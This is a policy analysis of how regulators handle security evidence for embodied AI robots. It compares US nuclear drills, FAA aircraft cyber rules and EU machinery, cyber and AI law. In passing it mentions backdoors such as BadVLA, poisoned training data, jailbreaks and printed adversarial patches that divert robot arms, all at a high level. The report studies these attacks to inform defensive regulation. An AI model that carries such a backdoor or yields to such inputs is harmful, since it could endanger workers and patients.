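Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist, called the planned exercises "a stage-managed event" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). He objects that plant managers will have a conflict of interest. The NRC replied that the conflict matters much less once the exercises are for training and no longer pass-or-fail, Timothy Gardner reports in *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* (2026).

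The NRC has a point, because a plant that loses nothing from a poor result has less reason to arrange an easy exercise. But an exercise without a pass mark is weaker evidence that the plant could stop an attack. A robot maker should run practice attacks for its own engineers, but it would still need a separate test to show the regulator.

The agency went further in June with a proposed rule, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Reactors would still have to defend against the design basis threat, but several requirements for the defence would change:

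- Plants would need to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance". The Commission has treated the two as equivalent since 2016.
- The minimum of ten armed responders would disappear, and a plant could rely entirely on police or other outside forces if the Commission approved.
- Guards would have two tactical drills a year instead of four.
- The goal would change from preventing serious damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel to keeping any release of radiation below a set dose.

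NRC chairman Ho Nieh defended the proposal in a press release, arguing that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. Critics see it as a way to cut spending on guards. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) warns that it would tolerate a larger radioactive release than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC expects existing plants to meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage. It estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all for the industry. The comment period ended on 27 July, and a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 11 January 2027 as the date for the final rule.

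So the NRC can make the test easier without changing the attacker, by changing who runs it or what counts as a successful defence. A robot regulator would have to specify the tester and the pass criteria as well as the attacker. If it specified a visitor with a colour printer as the attacker but let the maker decide whether hitting a bed counted as a failure, the maker could still choose the result.

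### Security evidence for aircraft networks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before anyone can fly it commercially in the United States. When a design has a new feature that the general standards don't cover, the FAA issues an extra requirement for that design, called a special condition. It has used special conditions for years for aircraft whose electronic systems connect to outside networks.

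Two FAA cybersecurity rules took effect on 18 June 2026 for a Honeywell modification of the Dassault Falcon 900EX business jet. The first requires Honeywell to identify and assess threats from unauthorised access from outside the aircraft, including during maintenance, and to protect the aircraft against them (PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet* (2026)). The second covers access from inside the aircraft, for example by a passenger with a laptop, and requires the design to isolate flight systems or protect them from accidental or deliberate changes (PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026)).

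In August 2024 the FAA proposed replacing this case-by-case approach with general standards for large aircraft, engines and propellers (*Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection*, 2024). It hoped common criteria would make certification cheaper and faster (AVweb, *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards For Aircraft*). As of 1 June 2026, it had still not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026).

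Makers usually produce their evidence by following an industry standard, called DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe. Take a technician's laptop that loads new software into an aircraft. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The maker agrees with the authority on what it will analyse and what evidence it will provide.
2. It lists the systems that need protection and every connection to them, including the laptop port.
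3. It works out what an attacker could do through each connection and rates the effect on the flight, from none to catastrophic.
4. It adds protection, such as a check that the software carries a valid signature, and assesses the remaining risk.
5. It tests whether the protection works and tries to defeat it.
6. It gives the authority a summary of the evidence, and gives operators instructions for keeping the protection effective.

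Here the maker describes the attacker, and the authority decides whether to accept that description. A maker could therefore make its job easier by assuming that no technician's laptop will carry malicious software, unless a reviewer objected. The standard covers only electronic interference and excludes physical attacks and jamming. A regime for robots would have to widen it to include printed patches, as with the vehicle rules.

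The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in July 2026 that the FAA's certification procedures matched federal and industry standards (Jamison, in *GAO Urges FAA & TSA to Strengthen Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026)). It also found no reports of a successful cyberattack on aircraft flight electronics (Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight*). The lack of reported attacks is encouraging, but it may be partly because few capable attackers have tried, so it doesn't show how well the certified protection would hold.

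### Who sees the evidence

In both industries, access depends on what a person needs to do with the information.

| Reader | Nuclear plants | Aircraft networks |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Outline of the threat; national totals of exercise results | Special conditions and published repair orders |
| Operator | Restricted details of the threat; results for its own plant | Instructions for keeping the aircraft secure; sometimes early warning of a flaw |
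| Outside reviewer | Congress receives a non-public enclosure | GAO audits the FAA's procedures |
| Regulator | The plant's security plans and the exercises themselves | The maker's risk assessment and test evidence |

Regulators can also widen access to security information over time, as the FAA did with a fault in certain Bombardier aircraft. Unlocked connection ports could let someone into the aircraft's network. Canada's aviation authority ordered a correction in January 2025, and in July the FAA sent its own order directly to the owners it knew of. The FAA published the order in February 2026, when many aircraft still lacked the locks (National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026)). Those owners had about seven months to act before the order became public. Waiting for the last repair could have left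 later buyers unaware of the problem for years.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

An attack-surface disclosure can save an attacker a lot of searching. If the delivery robot's public ledger marks the lift link "untested", that entry suggests where an attacker could start. Software makers often reduce this risk by publishing a flaw only after repairing it. But robot makers can be slow to repair flaws, as Unitree was in 2025, and some weaknesses of neural networks may never have a complete repair.

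Research on ordinary software gives this objection some support. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. But the earlier attacks had lasted 312 days on average, without any warning to the computers' owners.

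Disclosure also puts pressure on companies to release patches. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that at any given moment a software company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once a flaw was public. Both studies concern specific flaws in conventional software, which owners can often patch within days, so neither shows what would happen if a robot maker published a list of entry points.

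Defenders of disclosure reply that attackers can find flaws by themselves. This argument is much stronger for simple design flaws, such as Unitree's shared Bluetooth key, which anyone who buys one robot can look for, than for subtle ones. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 secret methods of attack and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. The real figure may be higher, because attackers don't announce what they find.

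Buyers also can't protect themselves from a weakness they don't know about. A hospital that knows its robots share a key can disable Bluetooth, keep the robots away from public corridors or buy another product. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the hospital has to guard every entry point, so withholding the information from both usually hurts the hospital more.

The maker can often warn people without publishing a working attack. In September 2026, GAO publicly warned in the second of its *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that text messages between pilots and controllers lack adequate authentication and encryption. It gave the example of an attacker who sends a false message cancelling a flight clearance. The report's summary describes the weakness and the danger but not how to exploit it. A robot maker could likewise disclose that a patch diverts the arm and keep the image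 file private. Some risk remains, because an attacker who learns that robots share a key knows it is worth buying one to extract the key.

Restricted access also becomes harder to maintain as more people receive the information. If each of $n$ people has an independent probability $q$ of leaking it in a year, the probability of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With 200 readers and a 1% chance that each one leaks the document, the chance of at least one leak is about 87%. These numbers are invented, but a robot sold to forty hospitals could easily have 200 readers, few of whom would have had the background checks that nuclear plants require. A maker should therefore give details of working attacks only to the few people who test or repair the robot. It should assume that anything every customer needs to know will eventually become public, and on balance it should publish such facts from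 the start unless a repair is nearly ready.

### What secrecy costs

Restricting information also makes it harder to build secure systems. The NRC requires plants and reactor designers to process safeguards information on standalone computers. Its June proposal would allow them to view it over suitably protected networks, partly because the current rule burdens companies that want to design security into new reactors from the start. A robot maker could have the same problem if its security team weren't allowed to tell the engineers who train the model which attacks had worked.

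Secrecy can make people more willing to report problems. In October 2026 the FAA finalised an order that protects safety information shared voluntarily through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. The agency worried that companies would share less if the public could later obtain their reports, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*. The order doesn't protect intentional falsification or reckless conduct, and it lets the FAA publish combined or anonymous findings. These limits are sensible, and robot makers' reports of near misses could have similar protection. But encouraging companies to report would be a poor reason to hide the results of compulsory tests, which they have to provide anyway.

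The biggest drawback is the loss of outside checking. Researchers found the Unitree flaws because they could buy the robots and publish their results. Nobody outside a small group can do the same for a nuclear plant's defences, so Lyman can criticise the new arrangement for exercises but can't examine a failed exercise and dispute its rating. The NRC's own advisory committee of reactor safety experts won't do this checking either, because a rule due to take effect in February 2027, unless it draws significant objections, treats threat assessment, physical security and force-on-force exercises as outside the committee's reviews (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)).

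For nuclear plants, secrecy may be justified despite that drawback, because a successful attack could contaminate a large area and there are few sites to inspect. The case for secrecy is weaker for a delivery robot, which strangers can watch in a corridor and buyers can take apart. A robot regulator that withheld test details could still publish the number of failures for each product. It could also let independent assessors repeat a sample of the tests and publish whether they got the same results.

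## European law for robots: machinery, cybersecurity and AI rules

In the European Union (EU), the hospital delivery robot would count as machinery, which covers nearly anything with a motor and a moving part. Its maker would therefore need a technical file, even though the robot probably falls outside medical-device law in the United States. But no authority would have to read the file before the robot went on sale. For most machines, the maker does the assessment itself, signs a declaration that the machine meets the legal requirements and attaches the CE marking, which allows sales throughout the EU.

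Three laws determine what the maker has to document. The Machinery Regulation is about injuries, the Cyber Resilience Act is about the security of connected products, and the AI Act is about AI systems it classifies as high-risk. They start to apply at different times.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment takes most of the AI Act's direct duties away from machinery |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must begin reporting exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act |
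| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for new AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

### Protection against tampering

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. The original date was 14 January, but the European Union corrected it in July 2023. The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so the maker of a robot like Unitree's G1 EDU might argue that the robot is exempt. That would be difficult if the maker also sold the robot to schools or companies.

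The maker starts with a risk assessment, identifying the hazards and estimating how severe and how probable an injury could be. It then reduces the risk in a fixed order: remove the hazard by design, add protection, and warn users about whatever remains. Estimating probability works for a worn brake but works badly for attacks, whose likelihood the FDA considers impossible to calculate from past data. The regulation has no separate method for attacks, so a maker that rates sabotage as improbable could justify doing little about it.

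It does, however, have specific requirements on "protection against corruption", which covers accidental and deliberate changes:

- Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation.
- The maker must identify the software and data on which the robot's legal compliance depends, and protect them adequately.
- The robot must be able to show at any time which software it has installed for safe operation.
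- The robot must collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, whether legitimate or not.

Several Unitree robots would have had trouble meeting the requirements on this list, because of the Go2's default password and the 2026 flaw in firmware updates. The list covers the Unitree cloud flaw less well, because it requires a robot to identify the software installed on it, while the faulty ownership check ran on the company's servers.

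### Whether the law covers a printed patch

The robot's control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement is wider than UN Regulation No. 155 for road vehicles, which defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to electrical and electronic components. If a printed patch made a robot arm swing into a worker, it would not matter under the robot requirement whether the attacker had tampered with a component.

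A maker could still argue that the law did not cover the patch. The requirement applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and fewer strangers could bring a printed patch into a locked factory hall than into a hospital. The maker could also argue that attacking a worker with a robot is unlawful, and cite a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, that limits findings of non-compliance to conditions that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

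The recital is a weak defence, because the binding text mentions malicious attempts and another recital says makers should take proportionate measures against them. The locked-hall argument is better, though it would need facts about who can enter the hall. Dozens of papers have been published on how to mislead robot models, so a maker would find it hard to call such an attack unforeseeable, even if nobody had tried it on that maker's robot. A vulnerability known only from published research could therefore create a duty to protect a product before anyone has shown that the product itself is vulnerable.

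The duty covers only safety. If an attacker used the delivery robot's cameras to record patients, the Machinery Regulation would be of little help, and the hospital would have to rely on privacy law and the Cyber Resilience Act.

### A file that may stay in a drawer

The machinery file contains the risk assessment, the design, the protective measures and the maker's test results. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it also describes, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits, its data, and how the maker developed and tested it. This could require much information about a VLA, but the regulation does not prescribe any attack test, number of trials or acceptable success rate.

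The maker must keep the file for at least ten years and show it to a national authority that gives reasons for asking. An authority can also request source code if it needs the code to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as software written in a programming language that humans can understand. Model weights are numbers, so they probably don't qualify. To get them, the authority would have to rely on a more general power to demand all the information needed to demonstrate conformity.

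If a machine endangers people even though its maker has followed every rule, a member state must require the company to remove the risk, withdraw the machine from sale or recall it. This safeguard is useful while the rules for learned models remain vague, but it normally depends on somebody noticing the danger after the robot is in use.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It also covers remote processing that the maker designs and the product needs in order to work, which would include the ownership check in Unitree's cloud. Medical devices and type-approved cars have their own rules.

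From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker to assess the product's cybersecurity risks, document the assessment and keep it up to date. The technical file must include the design, the risk assessment, the arrangements for handling vulnerabilities and reports of the tests that verified conformity. The maker must list the product's software components, provide a contact for reporting flaws, test the product's security regularly and supply security updates. It must keep handling vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Robots aren't on the Act's lists of "important" and "critical" products, which face stricter assessment, so a robot maker can usually assess its own compliance.

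These duties closely resemble the FDA's security file, except that no agency has to review the result before sale.

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The maker must send these reports to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also tell affected users. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

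The duty to report a vulnerability applies only if there is evidence that a malicious attacker has used it without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on their own robot doesn't count, so Laflamme's discovery that he could take control of a G1 would not have triggered the duty by itself, however serious the flaw.

The Act also requires makers to sell products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", where the risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. The requirement has two possible readings for a VLA. On a strict reading, a maker that has found an adversarial patch capable of diverting its robot can't sell that robot until it has fixed the problem, and a complete fix may be impossible. On a more flexible reading, the maker can sell the robot if other protection, such as an independent brake, keeps the risk acceptable. The flexible reading seems more sensible,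 because the strict one would penalise makers for testing their robots against such patches. A maker that never ran these tests could claim to know of no exploitable vulnerability, although it would have to explain why its risk assessment and regular tests had ignored the published attacks.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with attacks on learned models more directly than any of the other laws described so far. Its requirements for high-risk systems include these:

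- Article 11 and Annex IV require a technical file that describes the system's design, any pre-trained models it uses, its training data, its security measures and its tests, with dated and signed test reports.
- Article 13 requires instructions that tell the organisation using the system what levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the maker has tested, and what could reduce them.
- Article 15 requires resilience to errors and to attackers. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model fail.

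Article 15 would clearly cover both a backdoor like the one in *BadVLA* and a printed patch. It doesn't specify how many patches to try or whether the attacker should know about the defence.

These articles no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation to another list in the AI Act. Products on that list are subject to their own industry's law and only a few articles of the AI Act, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws. Patient-lifting robots that count as medical devices remain on the original list. If such a robot's AI is high-risk, the AI Act's requirements will apply to it directly from 2 August 2028.

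The European Commission, the EU's executive, must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by the same date. They must reflect the articles on technical files, instructions, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Robot makers therefore know roughly what the requirements will cover but not their wording. For about eighteen months after January 2027, the general machinery requirements will apply without any specific requirements for high-risk AI.

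The Commission will also have to decide what happens to robot models already on sale. For systems that stay directly under the AI Act, a maker that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type under the old rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If the Commission copied this for machinery, a maker could sell one robot in July 2028 and avoid the new requirements for hundreds more of the same type. Retraining might end the exemption, but only if the new weights counted as a significant change in design.

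Even the full AI Act may be a poor fit for machines that act independently. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are unsuitable measures of AI agents' performance, and that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse. They discuss agents in general, and a robot that loads one machine all day is easier to test than an agent that can use any website. Their criticism is more persuasive for a robot that accepts open-ended spoken instructions, because testers can't try every task someone might give it.

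### Standards still in preparation

Makers usually learn what a broad legal requirement means in practice from harmonised standards. These are European technical standards whose references the EU publishes in its Official Journal. A maker that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a maker that uses another method has to show that it meets the legal requirements.

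European standards bodies have been drafting EN 50742, a standard on protecting machinery against corruption, and circulated a draft for comment in 2025. The standard can give manufacturers a legal presumption of conformity only once it is finished and its reference appears in the Official Journal.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, now covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect the robot's safety. This makes it hard for makers of factory arms to leave security to others. But the standard doesn't provide a test method for adversarial patches, and it doesn't cover the delivery robot, which isn't an industrial robot.

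The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that makers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards are published. To avoid liability, they must also take account of the state of science and technology. On that advice, a robot maker should read the research on attacks, including those that no standard mentions.

The Commission can write "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't produce standards in time. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating document from March, covers further amendments to the Machinery Regulation on such specifications and on digitalisation. Makers can also use AI Act standards to meet the coming AI requirements for machinery until machinery-specific standards exist.

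### Who sees which document

The AI Act rows in this table apply directly to high-risk medical robots, for example, and indicate what the Commission must reflect in machinery law by 2028.

| Document | Who sees it | Does it list known attacks? | Does it require tests on the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery technical file | Authority on request; outside assessor if one is involved | No set list; the risk assessment should cover foreseeable attacks | Includes the maker's test results, but no attack test is prescribed |
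| Machinery instructions and declaration | Customer and authority | No; the instructions describe remaining risks | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act technical file | Authority on request; outside assessor if one is involved | No set list; it covers security risks and known vulnerabilities | Yes, but the maker largely chooses the tests |
| Cyber Resilience Act user information | Customer | Only circumstances that could create significant security risks | No |
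| Report of an exploited vulnerability | Authorities; affected users get a warning | Yes, the one under attack | No |
| Notice of a repaired vulnerability | Public | Yes, the one repaired | No |
| AI Act technical file | Authority on request; outside assessor if one is involved | No set list; it covers foreseeable risks and security measures | Yes, with signed and dated reports |
| AI Act instructions | Organisation using the system | Circumstances that could weaken robustness or security | Yes, they state the tested levels |

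A hospital or factory has no general right to read any of the three technical files. If the maker assesses its own product and no authority asks questions, nobody outside the company has to see the result of a failed attack test. The Machinery Regulation requires everyone who handles a file to keep trade secrets confidential unless disclosure is in the public interest. This rule protects legitimate business information, but a maker could also try to use it to withhold how many patches fooled its robot.

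The public learns most about vulnerabilities that the maker has already fixed, so it may never hear of a neural network weakness that has no complete fix.

### A factory robot with a fixed model

One hypothetical example is a robot arm that takes metal brackets from a bin and loads them into a welding machine. A VLA determines the arm's movements from camera images and a typed instruction. The model doesn't learn after sale. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the arm, and a separate safety controller, which the VLA can't override, stops the arm whenever somebody comes too close.

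The maker can assess this robot itself, because robots as such aren't on the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need special procedures. The scanner and controller may be on it if their suppliers sell them separately, because the list includes devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. Suppliers can assess listed components themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

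If the maker removes the scanner to save money and relies on the VLA to slow the robot when its cameras show a person, the VLA becomes the protection against injury. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body for systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The VLA uses machine learning and now ensures a safety function, so the requirement applies if its behaviour is at least partially "self-evolving", a term the regulation doesn't define.

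A narrow reading would exclude the fixed VLA, because "self-evolving" naturally suggests that the machine changes its own behaviour, and this model's weights do not change after sale. A recital excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving", and the regulation elsewhere refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to behaviour that evolves during its life. The legislative history also supports this reading, since the Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered AI systems that ensure safety functions in general, and the legislators chose narrower wording.

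A broader reading would include any safety function whose behaviour came from machine learning, even if the learning ended in the laboratory. Another recital cites the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment, and a fixed VLA has all four. The exclusion also describes software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which poorly describes a network that learned its movements from demonstrations. The recital does not clearly include or exclude the fixed VLA.

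The narrow reading fits the words better, and a maker would have a good chance of defending it, but its result is hard to justify on safety grounds. A maker would need an outside assessor for a network that keeps learning, but not for an equally opaque one with fixed weights, even if that network were the only protection between a moving arm and a worker. The maker would still have to show that the network was reliable enough to protect people, which would be very difficult with current test methods, so keeping the scanner is simpler.

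The case is also less clear if the robot stores memories of past tasks. Its behaviour might change from week to week while its weights stay the same, and the word "partially" could then bring it within the rule. Planned updates are different because the maker, rather than the machine, causes the change. According to a recital, the maker should cover foreseen software updates in its original risk assessment.

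If the safety function is self-evolving, a notified body must be involved in assessing that function, but not the rest of the robot. The maker can have the body examine a specimen of the design, assess the company's full quality system or check each unit. None of these procedures specifies an attack test for a VLA, so the quality of the check would depend heavily on the assessor's knowledge.

### Whether its AI is high-risk

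The same undefined term also affects which AI requirements the factory robot will face in 2028. These requirements will apply to AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. An AI component of a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine requires outside assessment. A VLA that isn't self-evolving normally doesn't trigger outside assessment of the machine, so it isn't high-risk. The duty to protect models from adversarial inputs could therefore exclude fixed VLAs, the kind that most published attacks have targeted.

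The definition of a safety component, which the European Union changed in July 2026, is also open to argument. It covers components meant to reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure endangers people or property. With the scanner in place, the VLA's purpose is to load brackets, and according to a recital, a system intended only for automation doesn't fulfil a safety function. But if a VLA error could make the robot throw a bracket at someone beyond the scanner's range, the part about dangerous failures could still apply. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft when the amendment was published.

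The factory might later retrain the model on its own brackets. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" for professional use takes on the maker's duties. A change counts as substantial only if the original maker did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as guards that affect the safety control system. New weights that made the arm easier to fool might not meet the last condition.

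The AI Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is broader. It includes unplanned changes that affect a system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI, so retraining that weakened the system's robustness could count. The Commission has no explicit instruction to carry this definition into machinery law.

### What the factory must be told

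The instructions must explain the robot's intended use, how people might foreseeably misuse it, the risks that remain despite the protection, and any training workers need. From December 2027, the factory must also receive a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, the date when security support ends, instructions for installing updates, and a description of known circumstances that could create significant security risks. The maker can decide whether to give the factory the list of software components.

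Suppose the maker's tests show that a patch on the bin makes the arm drop brackets in 30% of runs. If a falling bracket could hit someone's foot, the maker should describe the remaining risk in the instructions, though the law doesn't clearly require the 30% figure. If the brackets only land in a closed tray, the Machinery Regulation may not require a warning, because nobody would get hurt. The Cyber Resilience Act could still require one if the maker considered the security risk significant.

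For a high-risk AI system, the maker would have to state the level of robustness it had tested. The factory could also demand this figure in its purchase contract, along with the number of runs and a description of the attacker. At present, the contract is the only dependable way to get the figure.

If the VLA counts as self-evolving, the robot must also communicate to its operators, where relevant, what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. An end-to-end VLA that never writes out a plan can't easily do this. The maker might add a screen that displays a predicted path, but an explanation of why the robot will take that path would be hard to verify. The control system would also have to keep the robot within its defined task and movement space. The limit on movement space is much easier to enforce than the limit on the task.

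### Complaints about overlapping duties

Machinery makers faced having to assess one robot under three laws before the standards and national authorities were ready. The European Union acknowledges in the 2026 amendment that these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. This matters because about 98% of the industry's companies are small or medium-sized, and a firm with thirty employees may have no security specialist.

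The EU has said that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, because the Act deals with specific problems such as unpredictable models and attacks on them, and that companies can add these problems to the risk assessments they already carry out. But it has also said that machinery law and the AI Act "might lead to overlaps", which is why machinery now has its own arrangement. Both positions can be partly true, since few older machinery rules deal with adversarial inputs, but a maker could easily have had to describe the same emergency stop in two files.

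Other provisions reduce duplication without removing a test. A maker can use one declaration of conformity for several EU laws. A machine with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can be presumed to meet the rules on protection against corruption and on control systems, as far as the certificate covers them. High-risk AI systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the declaration covers them.

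That qualification matters because a file showing that a robot encrypts its messages and checks its updates shouldn't count as evidence that its camera model resists printed patches. The Commission will have to decide whether to include a similar shortcut in the new machinery requirements. If it does, it could require makers to state in the declaration which attacks on the model they tested. A maker could then run one set of patch trials and use the results in both files, which would address the complaint about double work without dropping the trials.

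## What a disclosure regime for embodied AI would have to contain

None of the regimes described so far fully covers the hospital delivery robot, but each already settles some of the questions that a regime for embodied AI would face, such as whose attack a product must survive and who may read the results.

| | Medical devices (US) | Road vehicles (UN Regulation No. 155) | Nuclear plants (US) | Aircraft networks (US) | Machinery (EU) |
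|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Application to sell a connected device | Application to approve a vehicle type | Operating a plant | Approval of a design with new outside connections | Sale of a machine |
| Who defines the attacker | Maker, with the FDA's advice | UN list of threats, plus the maker | Regulator | Maker, if the regulator agrees | Maker, who must cover foreseeable attacks |
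| Who tests | Maker, or testers it hires | Maker; the authority samples | Regulator until 2028, then the plant | Maker | Usually the maker; sometimes an outside body |
| Who sees the evidence | Regulator; hospitals get the labelling | Approval authority | Regulator; the public gets totals | Regulator; operators get instructions | An authority that asks for it |
| What reopens approval | A change that needs a new submission | A change that affects cybersecurity, or loss of the maker's certificate | Regular inspections take its place | A modification with new features | A substantial modification, or danger in use |
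| Penalty for omission | Hold, refusal or a statutory violation | Refusal or loss of approval | Findings against the plant | Refusal of approval | Correction, withdrawal or recall |

Outside the nuclear industry, manufacturers produce most of the evidence about their own products, and buyers see little of it. The rules for medical devices, vehicles and machinery don't specify how many attacks to try on a learned model, and none clearly makes retraining a reason to reopen approval.

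The regimes differ most in when an omission has consequences for the manufacturer. An incomplete security file can keep a medical device off the US market, while a European robot maker can leave a gap in its machinery file for years if no authority asks to see it. Cruise's experience suggests that companies worry more about losing permission to operate than about a later fine.

Only the nuclear regulator specifies the attacker that plants must defend against. It can stage mock attacks at every plant because there are few plants, but nobody could do that at every hospital that buys a robot. Most robot tests would therefore have to cover the product, with a shorter check at each site. The best starting point for embodied AI is probably the file the FDA requires, with a minimum attacker capability set by the regulator and more of the results going to the buyer than any of these industries allows.

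### Two proposals for robots

*Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) calls for mandatory testing and certification of embodied AI. A preprint version, *Embodied AI* (2025), gives the details. Every system would need a certificate for public use and a model card, a short standard description of a model. The card would state how the developer trained the system, how it performs on safety benchmarks, where it is meant to operate and what the maker has done to keep it safe. Governments could then forbid its use outside the stated settings and audit the makers. A children's toy would face easier tests than an autonomous limousine.

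Perlo and colleagues also want robots to carry a "black box" that records what the sensors detected and, if possible, the robot's reasoning in the minutes before an accident. They acknowledge that thieves could target these recordings, and the delivery robot's recordings would show patients.

They leave open whether a national laboratory or private companies should do the testing, and they haven't tried the scheme on a product. They want evaluations to cover cybersecurity and jailbreaks (instructions that get a model to ignore its safety rules), but their description of the card includes no entry for where an attacker could get in or what testers tried. They also write that outside bodies test whether machines comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation, but most makers assess their own machines, so certification would be a bigger change in Europe than they suggest.

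*Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, by Ando of Panasonic, addresses a narrower problem. Robot researchers mostly report whether a robot completed its task, which is little evidence of whether it is ready for a particular building. A hospital robot may drive well but depend on an engineer who restarts it several times a day, and a success rate would not reflect that labour. Ando proposes that research papers include a "deployment-evidence card" listing the robot and site, the number of trials, human interventions, set-up effort, delays, the safety monitor and the conditions the study excluded. Researchers would write "not measured" wherever they had no evidence.

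Ando also wants some qualities to act as gates, so that a robot can't make up for poor security by delivering meals quickly. The simplest rule of this kind is

$$\Psi = \left(\prod_{g \in R} \mathbf{1}[s_g \ge \theta_g]\right)\sum_{j \notin R} w_j s_j.$$

$R$ is the set of critical qualities, namely safety, security, governance, updates and awareness of the site's limits. Each has a score $s_g$ and a minimum $\theta_g$. The remaining qualities have scores $s_j$ and weights $w_j$. If the delivery robot scores 0.5 for security and the minimum is 0.8, the product is zero and so is $\Psi$, however well the robot makes deliveries. ROBOGATE's confidence score had no such rule, so a robot that never grasped an object got 49 points.

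Ando presents the card as a reporting norm and calls the wider agenda a research programme, not a compliance demand. Nobody has validated the card on a large scale, and it sets no universal thresholds. Requiring it before sale would go beyond this proposal. Security is one of the gates, but the card includes no description of an attacker, so a maker could complete it without testing against a printed adversarial patch.

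Ando explains how to test the idea. Researchers would record each robot's scores at the start of a trial and later count its interventions and serious failures. If robots with better scores did no better on those counts, Ando would change the measures. A regulator should plan the same check from the start, since the FDA's guidance offers no comparable evidence about its own file.

### What one developer publishes

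Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), published on 30 July, is the model card for a VLA that runs on a robot's own computer and is so far available only to selected testers. The card covers the model's inputs, outputs and intended use and, in very general terms, its training data. It also gives success rates for two kinds of robot that were new to the model. As training time per task increased, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the other.

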